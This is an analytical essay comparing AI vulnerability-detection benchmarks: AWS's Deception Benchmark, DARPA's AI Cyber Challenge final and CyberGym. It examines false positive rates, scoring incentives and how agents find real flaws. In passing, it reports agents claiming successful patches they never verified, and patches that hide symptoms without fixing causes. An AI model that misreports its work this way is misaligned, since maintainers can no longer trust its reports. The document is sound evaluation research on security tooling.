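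AWS has a commercial interest in the result because it sells security services. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) names two of its detection services, GuardDuty and Continuum. Evidence that general-purpose models raise too many false alarms could help AWS sell specialised tools, and in the announcement it urges security teams to ask vendors how their products do on tasks like these. But AWS did include its own model, Amazon Nova 2 Lite, which flagged 89.2% of the safe samples as vulnerable with a plain prompt. AWS published no result for its security products.

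### Twelve models and two prompts

AWS tested each model with two prompts. The direct prompt asks for a verdict. Proof-of-exploit prompting also asks the model to prove that an attacker could exploit the flaw. This proof is a written argument that nobody runs, unlike the proofs that automatic validators execute against live targets. With either prompt, the model answers in one turn, without tools.

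The table shows five of the models. The net score is again recall minus the false positive rate.

| Model | Prompt | False positive rate | False negative rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | direct | 41.5% | 5.2% | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | proof of exploit | 24.9% | 16.8% | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | direct | 74.7% | 2.2% | 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | proof of exploit | 31.8% | 19.2% | 0.49 |
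| Claude Opus 4.8 | direct | 95.7% | 0.2% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | proof of exploit | 32.5% | 16.4% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | direct | 81.0% | 1.5% | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | proof of exploit | 10.1% | 33.6% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | direct | 92.5% | 0.9% | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | proof of exploit | 58.6% | 23.1% | 0.18 |

With the direct prompt, no model missed more than 5.2% of the vulnerable samples, but most did so by reporting nearly every sample as vulnerable. Mistral Large reported 99% of the safe samples. Opus 5 was the clear exception, reporting 41.5%, and the next lowest was Sonnet 5 at 74.7%.

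AWS thinks a model should at least keep its rates of false positives and missed vulnerabilities each below 10% before production use. None of the 12 models did so with either prompt. When it had to prove an exploit, GPT-5.4 almost met the limit for false positives but missed a third of the vulnerabilities.

### Caution or better judgment

The second prompt cut false positives by 17 to 74 percentage points and raised every model's net score, with gains ranging from 0.05 for Opus 5 to 0.47 for Opus 4.8. The models were selective in which reports they dropped. GPT-5.4 reported 71 fewer of every 100 safe samples as vulnerable, but only 32 fewer of every 100 vulnerable ones.

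Even so, a higher net score doesn't prove that a model judged the code better. A model might rate how likely each sample is to be vulnerable and report every sample rated above some threshold. If the threshold is very low, the model reports nearly all samples of both kinds, and the net score is close to zero even if it rates the vulnerable ones much higher. Raising the threshold would then improve the net score without changing how the model ranks the samples.

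Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, has a measure that separates the two effects. It assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve for safe samples and another of the same width for vulnerable ones. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate),

where z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A change of threshold moves both rates but leaves d′ as it was. From a model's d′ with the direct prompt and its false positive rate with the second prompt, one can therefore calculate what its recall would have been if the second prompt had only made it more cautious. The figures below apply this to AWS's published rates.

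| Model | d′, direct | d′, proof of exploit | Recall expected from caution alone | Actual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.84 | 1.64 | 88% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.35 | 1.34 | 81% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.16 | 1.43 | 76% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.29 | 1.70 | 51% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.93 | 0.52 | 87% | 77% |

GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8 seem to have judged the code better when they had to prove an exploit, while Sonnet 5 only became more cautious. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found fewer vulnerabilities than caution alone would predict, perhaps because some real flaws are hard to prove in a single written answer. For two of the 12 models, d′ can't be calculated because the share of vulnerable samples they missed with the direct prompt rounds to 0.0%. Among the other ten, d′ rose for five, fell for four and stayed level for one, and the average change was close to zero.

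These calculations are rough because the two curves may have different widths and Opus 4.8's first d′ depends on about ten missed samples. They still suggest that most of the apparent improvement came from greater caution in flagging code. That caution can be useful, since a team with few engineers may prefer GPT-5.4's 10% false positive rate even though the model misses a third of the vulnerabilities.

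The size of the effect also undermines AWS's claim that the benchmark measures a model's "intrinsic ability to understand code". With the direct prompt, Opus 4.8 is one of the worst models in the test, but with the other prompt it is only slightly behind Opus 5, even though its understanding of code cannot have changed.

### Precision when vulnerabilities are rare

About half of the scored samples are vulnerable. At that prevalence, 77% of Opus 5's claims with proof-of-exploit prompting are right. If it had the same error rates on 1,000 functions of which 10 were vulnerable, it would make about 8 true claims and 247 false ones, a precision of about 3%. Its precision would be about 2% with the direct prompt, and GPT-5.4's would be about 6% with proof-of-exploit prompting. A model that exactly met AWS's minimum bar would reach only about 8%, like the model in the first section's example.

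But 3% is too pessimistic as a forecast for ordinary code, because the benchmark's safe samples are designed to look vulnerable, unlike most safe code. *SastBench* (2026), a benchmark of alerts from automatic code scanners, argues conversely that testing models on ordinary harmless code overestimates them, because most of it is easy to dismiss, and that safe code that has already triggered a scanner is a better test of judgment.

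For a rough comparison, DZone, a website for software developers, describes a test in which Claude Code with Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's Codex with o4-mini searched 11 large Python web applications for vulnerabilities. Security researchers checked the findings by hand, and 14% of Claude Code's and 18% of Codex's were real. Both models are much older than Opus 5, and the figures come from a security vendor, but they suggest that precision on ordinary software can be several times higher than 3%.

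The benchmark's error rates apply better to reviewing code already flagged as suspicious. If 14% of that code were vulnerable, the same share as in Claude Code's findings, Opus 5 with proof-of-exploit prompting would be right in about 35% of its claims. It would discard three quarters of the false alarms and one in six of the real vulnerabilities.

### The effect of selecting hard samples

Selection can greatly distort an error rate. Suppose a model wrongly reports 50 of 1,000 safe functions as vulnerable, a false positive rate of 5%. If an evaluator keeps only those 50 functions, the same model's rate on the new set is 100%. AWS's loop was less mechanical than this, because it also rewrote samples and used more than one model. But a false positive rate from the Deception Benchmark still measures performance on code that AWS kept because it was hard for models, rather than on code that a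 developer is likely to submit.

Selection can also distort comparisons between models. A model that AWS used in the loop would tend to do worse than an equally good model that it did not use, because the loop removed samples the first model found easy. AWS's announcement does not name the models used, calling them only "frontier models". OpenAI's models got worse with each release. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had net scores of 0.18, 0.11 and 0.07 with the direct prompt, and 0.56, 0.24 and 0.18 with the other. The newer models may be more inclined to see vulnerabilities everywhere, or AWS may have chosen the samples partly because those models failed on them. Opus 5's large lead could likewise reflect either the model itself or how AWS selected the samples.

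*ABSENTIA* (2026) reports a very different test of Claude Sonnet 5. The paper presents a tool that uses language models to look for missing permission checks in web applications, and tries it on other flaws in the Python version of the OWASP Benchmark. With Sonnet 5, the tool averaged a 14% false positive rate and 95% recall over eight kinds of flaw. On AWS's samples, the model's false positive rate was 74.7% with the direct prompt and 31.8% with the other prompt.

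Sample selection probably explains part of this gap, but not necessarily most of it. *ABSENTIA* uses the model in several stages, while AWS allows it one answer. The OWASP programs are also public, so Sonnet 5 may have learned their patterns in training. Within the OWASP set, the false positive rate ranged from zero for SQL injection to 46% for LDAP injection, a similar attack on directory services. Sonnet 5's false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the samples and the setup.

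### Whether more passes would help

Security products that use language models usually search the repository, run commands and check their own findings. Help Net Security's *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* therefore warns against reading AWS's results as a measure of complete products, and AWS agrees that it did not test such systems.

AWS nevertheless doubts that more steps would solve the problem. An agent attacking a target can confirm success by running the exploit, but it has no equivalent test to confirm that code is safe. "Extra iterations re-sample the same judgment rather than confirm a negative," AWS argues, and a model that cannot recognise an effective protection will not recognise it by trying again.

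The argument is right that one working exploit proves a vulnerability exists, while no number of failed attempts can rule one out, because a better attacker might succeed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* describes an audit by the security company Echo in which 42 of 55 serious findings passed an automated proof test. The other 13 may be false claims, or real flaws that the test could not trigger.

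But a reviewer can label code safe on good evidence, without proof. Suppose half of the samples are vulnerable, and an agent can build a working exploit for 80% of those and for none of the safe ones. After one failed attempt, the chance that the sample is vulnerable drops from 50% to about 17%. Further attempts help only if they can succeed where the first failed. If a second attempt is independent of the first and also fails, the chance drops to about 4%. If it only repeats the first attempt's mistakes, which is the situation AWS describes, the chance stays at about 17%.

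Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, tested this on alerts from automatic scanners. They gave three agent frameworks (Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent) an alert and access to the code, and asked whether the alert was real or a false alarm. In one example, a program stores a user's input under one name and a fixed, harmless value under another, then runs a system command with the harmless value. Two scanners flagged the program because they could not tell the two values apart.

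SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 identified 95.5% of the false alarms in one set of C and C++ alerts, compared with 36.4% for plain prompting. The alerts dated from after the model's training cutoff, so it could not have memorised the answers. The set may have been small, since both percentages would fit 22 false alarms. But the difference is large, and Xiong and Zhang attribute it mainly to the agent's ability to follow code across files and work over several turns. Giving the model a larger fixed excerpt of the code helped less.

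This is good evidence against the strong form of AWS's claim. An agent that opens another file and finds the check that blocks an attack has new evidence, so it is not just re-sampling its earlier judgment.

Other results favour AWS. In the same study, agents helped Claude and GPT-5 but not DeepSeek Chat, which did best on the OWASP programs with plain prompting, so the gain depended on the underlying model. The agents that removed the most false alarms also risked suppressing real vulnerabilities. The model mattered in *ABSENTIA* too, where replacing an older model, MiniMax-2.5, with Sonnet 5 in the same tool lowered the false positive rate from 42% to 14% and raised recall from 85% to 95%. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk on the company XBOW's hacking agents, Dolan-Gavitt (2025) rejected the idea that false positives disappear once a model can run commands and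 try to confirm its findings.

AWS has invited developers to run complete systems on the Deception Benchmark. The environment-gated samples would be an especially demanding test of AWS's argument, because they already place the relevant policy next to the code. If an agent did much better on these samples than the same model did in a single turn, finding another file could not explain the improvement.

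## The final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, automated systems received whole programs and had to find vulnerabilities without knowing whether there were any or how many. In the Deception Benchmark, by contrast, a model receives one sample at a time and gives a verdict on it.

DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the competition from 2023 to 2025. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. In the final, each team's software had to work for about 143 hours without human help, on a budget of $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. The rules are in DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025). Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later analysed the results in *SoK*, using the organisers' database and the teams' source code, and presented the study at the USENIX Security conference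 in August 2026. Their group is not the one that built Cybench. It includes organisers of the competition and researchers from Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, so the study is well informed but not independent.

### Whole programs and proposed changes

The organisers built 48 scored challenges from 24 open-source projects in C and Java. The projects ranged from 16,000 lines of code to 4.9 million, in the network analyser Wireshark. The organisers put 63 vulnerabilities into the challenges and wrote most of them by hand, imitating old flaws, so that language models could not have seen them in training.

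Sixteen challenges were full scans, in which systems had 12 hours to look for vulnerabilities anywhere in a program. The other 32 were delta scans, in which systems had six hours to examine a program and a proposed change to it. Only vulnerabilities that the change introduced or exposed counted. For example, if a change turned on a setting that made old, faulty code reachable, a system could earn points for finding the old flaw.

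Each challenge came with one or more harnesses, small programs that feed an input into one part of the software. To claim a vulnerability, a system had to submit a proof, consisting of an input and the name of the harness to run it with. The organisers ran the input, and if it reliably crashed the program, the claim was correct. They could also build the program with a sanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it does something forbidden, such as reading outside its own memory.

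DARPA's guide told teams only that challenges contained an "unspecified number" of vulnerabilities. Teams also earned points for real flaws unknown to the organisers if an input could trigger them through a harness.

During the final, the organisers also broadcast 13 bug reports in the format that automatic code scanners use. Each report gave the type and location of an alleged flaw in the code, and the systems could label it correct or incorrect. Eight reports were valid and five were not.

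### Points and the accuracy multiplier

The systems could earn points in four ways:

| Submission | Points | What it had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | 1 to 2 | Crash the program reproducibly |
| Patch | 3 to 6 | Fix at least one vulnerability and pass the program's functional tests |
| Assessment | 0.5 to 1 | Label a broadcast report correctly |
| Bundle | −4 to 7 | Correctly link a proof, patch or broadcast report for the same vulnerability |

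Proofs, patches and assessments lost value steadily over time, falling to half at the deadline. The penalty for a wrong bundle was half the value of the proof and patch in it. Zhang and colleagues give −7 as the lowest possible score for a bundle, but the formula in DARPA's guide applies the bonus for including a broadcast report only when every link is right, so the bonus cannot add to the penalty for a wrong bundle.

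The organisers added up these points for each challenge and multiplied the total by

1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of the system's counted submissions on that challenge that were accurate. A system with 90% accurate submissions kept 99.99% of its points. At 50% it kept 93.75%, and at 10% it still kept 34%.

The organisers counted a submission as inaccurate if it was

- a proof that did not reproduce a crash,
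- a patch that did not apply, broke the build or fixed no known vulnerability,
- a patch that was redundant because the same team's other patches already covered those vulnerabilities,
- a wrong assessment, or one that the team later replaced,
- a wrong or duplicate bundle.

Some failures did not affect r. The organisers ignored duplicate proofs, because different inputs that trigger the same flaw are useful for testing patches. They also ignored patches that built correctly but failed the functional tests, since developers often revise a patch after such a failure. The rule on duplicates helped Lacrosse, one of the seven teams, whose crippled system submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single vulnerability.

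### What a false claim cost

Suppose a system has submitted five correct proofs on a challenge, for 10 points at full value. One false claim lowers r to 5/6 and the multiplier to 1 − (1/6)⁴, so the score falls by about 0.0077 points, to 9.9923. A correct claim would have added 2 points. Submitting the claim therefore raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being right is above 0.0077 / 2.0077, or about 0.4%.

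Further false claims cost more, but the chance required to justify another one does not keep rising:

| False claims already made | Score | Chance of being right that justifies another claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 9.99 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 9.38 | 11% |
| 10 | 8.02 | 11% |
| 20 | 5.90 | 8% |

A system with five correct proofs could therefore raise its expected score by submitting any claim with a 12% chance of being right, no matter how many false claims it had already made. Just before the deadline, when a proof earned only 1 point, the required chance would still have been below 20%.

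Only four of the 48 challenges contained five or more known vulnerabilities, and most had one or none. If a system had submitted one correct proof, worth 2 points, a false claim lowered its score by 0.125 points, so another claim was worth making only if it had at least about a 6% chance of being right. If the system had also patched the vulnerability and correctly bundled the patch with the proof, its three accurate submissions earned 12 points, and a false claim lowered its score by 0.05 points.

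If a system could not score any points on a challenge, false claims did not lower its score. The multiplier applied to a total of zero, so a hundred false claims scored the same as no submissions. Wrong bundles were the only submissions with negative points, but they lost half the value of their proof and patch, which in this case was also zero. A system could not be sure that it was in this position, since it might still find a real vulnerability before the deadline, and its earlier false claims would then reduce the points for that find. But the scoring gave it no reason to conclude that a program was sound and report nothing.

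According to DARPA's guide, the multiplier is meant to reward accuracy and discourage "brute-force or oracle approaches", in which a system submits guesses until one works. DARPA did not design it to require confidence. The multiplier discourages guessing reasonably well, because a large number of guesses pushes it towards zero. DARPA also warned teams against exploiting the scoring formula without addressing vulnerabilities. But if five of a team's ten reports are wrong, the multiplier lowers its score by only about 6%, and a maintainer who received those reports would probably want a larger penalty.

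### Vulnerabilities found and claims rejected

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 known vulnerabilities, or 86%, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figure was 37%. The finalists patched 43 vulnerabilities, which DARPA's announcement describes at one point as 68% of those they identified. It is 68% of all 63 and 80% of the 54. (DARPA first gave the total as 70 and later corrected it.)

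The 86% is the combined result of seven systems. Team Atlanta, the winner, had 43 accurate proofs, more than any other team, so no single system found more than 43 of the 63 (68%). Team Atlanta may have found fewer, because some of its proofs may have been for previously unknown vulnerabilities.

The table shows Zhang and colleagues' figures for each team. The numbers of proofs and patches leave out submissions that did not count towards accuracy, such as duplicate proofs.

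| Team | Proofs | Accurate | Patches | Accurate | Points lost to the multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 100% | 37 | 84% | 0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 31 | 90% | 24 | 79% | 0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 55 | 62% | 63 | 32% | 16.3 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 35 | 80% | 60 | 23% | 13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 31 | 90% | 11 | 100% | 0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 45 | 91% | 4 | 75% | 0.3 | 105.0 |
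| Lacrosse | 1 | 100% | 3 | 33% | 1.1 | 9.6 |

Across all teams, 203 of 241 proofs (84%) were accurate. Theori submitted 21 of the 38 inaccurate proofs, as well as 43 inaccurate patches. These errors lowered its score by only about 7%, but that was enough to drop it from second place to third, behind Trail of Bits, and reduce its prize from $3 million to $1.5 million. The multiplier changed no other ranking.

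Zhang and colleagues found that most of Theori's and Fuzzing Brain's inaccurate submissions came in bursts on a few challenges. They think weak checks for duplicate patches may have caused these bursts, rather than generally poor work. The multiplier applied to each challenge separately, so a burst on one challenge did not affect the points from any other.

The final scores are a poor measure of skill at finding vulnerabilities, because several systems broke down. Trail of Bits and Theori scored little after the third and fourth of the seven phases, probably because a Wireshark challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's main scheduling machine ran out of memory early on. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its points for patches because of a software bug, and Team Atlanta's system failed on every challenge from one Java project without reporting an error. The models are also more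 than a year old, so the scores are an even poorer guide to what current systems could do.

### Thirteen reports to judge

The broadcast reports tested judgment most directly, because each system received a suspected flaw and had to decide whether it was real. Answering "valid" every time would have been right for 8 of the 13 reports. Only 42-b3yond-6ug, with 10 right, and Shellphish, with 9, did better. Fuzzing Brain got 7, Team Atlanta 6, Theori apparently 5, Trail of Bits 1 and Lacrosse none. Even the best result is weak evidence of skill, since someone tossing a coin would get at least 10 of 13 right about 5% of the time.

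Some of the low totals reflect a choice not to answer. Team Atlanta's and Trail of Bits' systems called a report valid only if it matched one of their own crashes, and otherwise submitted no answer. Fuzzing Brain's system did the same, but could also call a report valid if a language model judged it valid. These three systems therefore could not earn a point on any of the five invalid reports.

Their caution did not suit the scoring rules. For a team with 12 points from three accurate submissions, a wrong assessment lost about 0.05 points and a right one earned up to 1, so an assessment with even a 50% chance of being right was worth submitting. Confirming a valid report could also add as many as 3 points to a bundle, while rejecting an invalid one earned at most 1 point.

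The results change if a missing answer counts as "invalid". Fuzzing Brain confirmed seven of the eight valid reports and at most one of the five invalid ones, so it was right in 11 or 12 of 13 cases, more than 42-b3yond-6ug. (Zhang and colleagues give Fuzzing Brain's accuracy as 100% in one place and 87.5% in another, perhaps because it replaced an answer.) Team Atlanta confirmed six valid reports but also two invalid ones, after wrongly matching its own crashes to them. Trail of Bits confirmed one valid report and no invalid ones. On the net score used for paired functions (recall minus the false positive rate), Fuzzing Brain would get 0.88, or 0.68 if it did confirm an invalid report, Team Atlanta would get 0.35, and Trail of Bits 0.13.

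The numbers are too small to rank the teams with any confidence, but they show that the official score depended both on how well a system could recognise an invalid report and on whether its designers let it mark reports as invalid.

### Challenges without an injected vulnerability

Some challenges contained no injected vulnerability and served only as places to look for unknown ones. Zhang and colleagues count eight, but their list of challenges includes twelve such challenges (seven full scans and five delta scans). The list is probably right, because the other 36 challenges account for all 63 known vulnerabilities.

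Zhang and colleagues counted 25 previously unknown vulnerabilities that the systems found in the final, while DARPA had earlier counted 18. Only two of the 25 came from the twelve empty challenges, one in a healthcare data project and the other in the monitoring tool HertzBeat. Thirteen came from PDFBox and POI, two Java libraries for reading documents, which also contained 16 of the injected vulnerabilities.

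In the other ten empty challenges, no system found anything that counted. There may have been no vulnerabilities to find, the systems may have missed real ones, or some of the systems may have stopped working.

It is also unclear how many false claims the systems made on the empty challenges, because Zhang and colleagues report accuracy by team across all challenges. A false positive rate for the empty challenges, such as the share on which a system submitted at least one wrong proof, would have usefully complemented the 86% recall. The organisers' database should contain the data to calculate it.

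In the delta scans, the size of a change may also have revealed whether the organisers had put a vulnerability in it. The changes with a known vulnerability ranged from 163 to 1,407 lines, while the five without one ranged from 3,232 lines to over a million. A system with this information could have told the two groups apart by size alone. There is no evidence that any team did this, and DARPA forbade attempts to recognise the organisers' own code by its style, but anyone reusing these challenges should first match the sizes of the two groups.

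Even without that clue, a team could reasonably expect to find something, because three quarters of all challenges, and 27 of the 32 delta scans, contained at least one known vulnerability. The rules did not promise one, but a team that had worked out how common vulnerabilities were would have had little reason to give up early.

### Searching from a marked entrance

The supplied harnesses narrowed the search. An auditor of ordinary software first has to work out where an attacker's data can enter the program, but in the final a vulnerability counted only if it was reachable from one of the harnesses. Systems sometimes still had to choose where to start, because although some projects had a single harness, the network library nDPI had 55 and Wireshark had 47. The organisers prepared five extra challenges without harnesses but did not score them.

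Harnesses also let a tool find vulnerabilities without understanding the code. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and records the ones that crash it. After the competition, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, with no language model, on the harnesses that reach known vulnerabilities. It found 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities, 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow stricter formats.

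This comparison favours the fuzzer, because it did not have to choose among harnesses or share its computers with other tasks. The organisers also deliberately made some of the vulnerabilities easy to find, because in Wireshark and two other projects they mainly wanted to test patching and whether systems could recognise duplicates. Finding 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities therefore required less skill at search than it seems.

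Six of the systems each found between 7 and 16 vulnerabilities that the fuzzer missed, 22 different ones in all. Language models were probably the main reason, because three of these systems consisted of little more than basic fuzzing and language models. The models could read the code, work out what format an input needed, and write a small program to produce such an input. Random variation rarely produces a valid spreadsheet, for instance, or text that still triggers a flaw after the software being tested has decoded it.

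However, 15 of those 22 vulnerabilities were in delta scans, where the proposed change showed which code to suspect. If a change covers a few hundred lines in a program of several hundred thousand, the system can skip most of the search. The evidence that language models helped is therefore strongest for the tasks that required the least searching.

Not knowing how many vulnerabilities there were also caused trouble. The network proxy shadowsocks-libev contained five similar flaws in one large function. They differed only in the line where the program crashed, and several systems mistook the crashes for duplicates. A solver who knew there were five would have had a reason to look again. In PDFBox, six vulnerabilities that made the program hang or run out of memory shared a single harness. Once the fuzzer triggered a shallower one, it kept triggering it and could not reach the deeper ones.

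### Judgment with a crash to check it

A system could test whether a suspected vulnerability was real by building the program, running an input through the harness and seeing whether the program crashed. It could repeat this test as often as it liked before submitting anything, so it did not need to judge from the code alone. It could also check with the organisers' server during the round whether a submission had passed, though wrong guesses counted against it.

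The 84% accuracy of the proofs is therefore not comparable with the precision of a model that reads functions and classifies them as vulnerable or safe. A system could wrongly flag a hundred harmless functions, fail to crash any of them, and submit only one working proof for another function. Its record would contain one accurate claim and no false ones. As in a capture-the-flag challenge, the hundred wrong guesses would only use up computing time.

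The organisers rejected a crash if they could not reproduce it, which may reflect a system's testing more than its understanding of the code. Some systems also threw away valid proofs because they ran them only once, while the organisers ran each proof up to 100 times by default. One flaw in the Linux component systemd, for example, crashed the program only on the second run. Producing a crash is also less than exploitation as the term is used here, because the systems did not have to turn the crash into a working attack.

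The check is weaker for patches. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI coding agents working proofs for all 63 vulnerabilities and asked them to write patches. The researchers then read every patch that built, stopped the crash and passed the functional tests. Twenty of Claude Code's 53 such patches were wrong, as were 26 of the 57 from MultiRetrieval, a simpler agent. Some hid the symptom without fixing the cause. For example, an agent might limit the number of repetitions in a program that looped forever.

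Theori's, Fuzzing Brain's and Lacrosse's systems could submit a patch for a suspected vulnerability that they had not managed to trigger, so they sometimes had to judge without a crash whether it was real. The scoring rules favored submitting, since a correct patch earned up to 6 points and a wrong one carried little or no penalty. The teams were still careful. Theori's system waited at least 45 minutes and took its earlier success with patches into account, Fuzzing Brain's waited until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse's waited until 30 minutes before the deadline.

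These three systems had the least accurate patches, with 23% to 33% accepted, compared with 75% to 100% for the four that normally patched only what they could crash. The published figures do not establish that judgment without a crash was much worse, because they do not separate patches with a proof from those without one, and they count redundant patches as inaccurate even if they work. Separating patches with and without a proof would show how often these systems were right about a vulnerability they could not trigger, which is closer to what a human auditor has to decide.

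## CyberGym and BountyBench, where agents search real code with varying information

The systems in DARPA's final received no description of the flaws they were looking for. In CyberGym and BountyBench, agents get different amounts of information about the same vulnerabilities, so the change in score indicates how much each piece of information helps. Even when agents get the least information, neither benchmark fully withholds the promise that a vulnerability exists. But both run an agent's attack on fixed copies of the software, and in CyberGym this revealed how many flaws a "fixed" program can still contain.

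### A crash before the patch and none after

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 software projects, mostly written in C and C++. The vulnerabilities come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously runs fuzzers on open-source software. For each one, the researchers identified the patch that fixed it and built the program from the code just before and just after that patch. The median program has about 387,000 lines of code, and the median patch changes seven lines.

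In the main task, an agent receives the unpatched code and a short description of the vulnerability, and must write an input that triggers it. This proof of vulnerability counts only if it crashes the unpatched version and not the patched one, with a sanitizer running in both. Requiring that the patched version not crash ties the proof to the listed vulnerability, because an input that crashes both versions must be triggering some other flaw, or one that the patch only partly fixed.

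The agent can test as many inputs on the unpatched program as its step limit allows without lowering its score. It normally has no patched program to try them on, so it can't be sure that a crash is the right one, but its instructions are still to "stop when you trigger the crash".

### What each level still promises

CyberGym has four levels of information. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 in the OpenHands framework, with up to 100 steps per task.

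| Level | What the agent receives | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The unpatched code | 3.5% |
| 1 | Also a description of the vulnerability | 9.4% |
| 2 | Also a trace of the function calls that led to a known crash | 13.1% |
| 3 | Also the patch and the patched code | 17.1% |

The extra information raised the success rate almost fivefold, but even with the patch, GPT-4.1 failed on 83% of the tasks. Finding the faulty code was therefore only part of the difficulty, because the agent also has to build a file that the program accepts and that reaches the flaw. At level 1, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 43.5% of the tasks whose known proof was shorter than 10 bytes, but on only about 3% to 6% of those whose proof was longer than 100 bytes.

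The step from level 0 to level 1 is hard to interpret because it changes what counts as success as well as how much the agent knows. At level 0 the agent may look for any vulnerability, but the score counts only the listed one. An agent that finds a different flaw, sees the crash and stops as instructed gets no credit. The 3.5% is how often GPT-4.1 happened to find the listed vulnerability, and it may have found others. Memory of published reports probably doesn't explain the figure. Among 142 vulnerabilities disclosed after GPT-4.1's training cutoff, it reproduced five at level 0, also 3.5%.

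Level 0 withholds the type and location of the vulnerability but not its existence. At every level, the agent reads a file that begins with the statement that the supplied files "describe a software vulnerability" and lists the code as "source code of the vulnerable program". This wording remains at level 0, even though the agent receives only the code and no description of a vulnerability. The agent also has no way to report that it found nothing.

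Wang and colleagues published a level 0 run in which GPT-4.1 was promised a vulnerability in Wireshark but given no description of it. The agent fixated on a single function, eventually decided that no part of the program called it, submitted ten megabytes of zeros in case that caused a crash, and ended with "All done! What's next on the agenda?" Stopping was a mistake because Wireshark did contain a vulnerability, but the same decision might have been right on a target without one.

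GPT-4.1 stopped early without success in 26% to 30% of its runs, depending on the level. Wang and colleagues combine runs in which the agent gave up with runs in which it wrongly declared success. For measuring judgment, these are opposite errors, because only the second involves a false claim. Separate counts would have given CyberGym at least a rough measure of false claims.

### An open-ended search of 431 projects

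Wang and colleagues also used the level 0 setting on current software, where nobody knew whether there were vulnerabilities to find. They ran OpenHands with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the latest versions of 431 open-source projects, which together contain 1,748 programs that accept test inputs.

| | Crashes | Distinct new vulnerabilities, confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 56 | 22 |

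Both models found four of these, so the total is 25. Several crashes can come from one vulnerability, so the table does not imply a precision of about 40%. The paper does not report how many of the other crashes were duplicates and how many the researchers rejected.

The paper also gives no count of the attempts that failed. If each model had one run per program, GPT-5 produced a crash in about 3% of its runs. In the other 97%, the agents may have reported finding nothing, or they may have described a vulnerability they could not trigger. A maintainer would care a great deal about the difference. Agents do sometimes make claims they have not confirmed. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) read 200 runs of Claude Opus 4.5 on a later benchmark and found agents claiming successful patches without verifying them, but they don't give a count either.

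GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 both in this search and on CyberGym's main task, and Wang and colleagues conclude that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for real-world ability. Two models are too few to support that conclusion. However, the open-ended search shows that agents from 2025 could find real, unknown vulnerabilities without a description, which no score on known vulnerabilities can show.

### Why a patched program is not a clean one

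Agents sometimes found new vulnerabilities while trying to reproduce old ones. Across all the experiments on known vulnerabilities, Wang and colleagues counted 759 proofs that crashed a patched version of a program. These were spread over 60 of CyberGym's 188 projects, or nearly a third. For scale, the 11 models in the main comparison made about 960 successful reproductions in total, though the 759 proofs come from a wider set of runs.

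The researchers then tried the 759 proofs on the latest versions of the programs. Only 35 still caused a crash, and these came from nine vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. On average, the nine had been in the code for at least 969 days. The other 724 proofs no longer worked, presumably because developers had fixed those flaws or changed the code around them. The patched versions therefore already contained other flaws. A patched version from 2019 has one fewer vulnerability than the program had before the patch, but it still has every other flaw that developers found later.

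Some of the crashes were caused by the original vulnerability. To find these, the researchers looked for proofs that crashed the patched version in much the same way as the known proof had crashed the unpatched one, then read the similar cases by hand. They found 18 cases, across 15 projects, in which the patch was incomplete.

The paper's introduction lists 17 incomplete patches and 10 new vulnerabilities from these proofs, but its detailed analysis lists 18 and 9. The second pair is almost certainly the final one, because the abstract gives a total of 34 new vulnerabilities, which equals these 9 plus the 25 from the open-ended search. The appendix's breakdown by type also adds up to 34, and the abstract of the preprint, *CyberGym* (2025), has the same totals of 34 and 18.

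Not all 34 are serious. Thirteen are null pointer dereferences, in which a program tries to use an address that points nowhere, and 11 are stack overflows, which can happen when input is nested too deeply. These flaws often only crash the program. A sanitizer flags them just as it flags flaws that let an attacker take control, so the test used to count confirmed vulnerabilities is fairly lenient.

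### True findings missing from the answer key

CyberGym counts all 759 crashes of patched versions as failures. This is reasonable for testing whether an agent can reproduce a particular vulnerability, but it makes less sense at level 0, where the agent doesn't know which vulnerability is listed.

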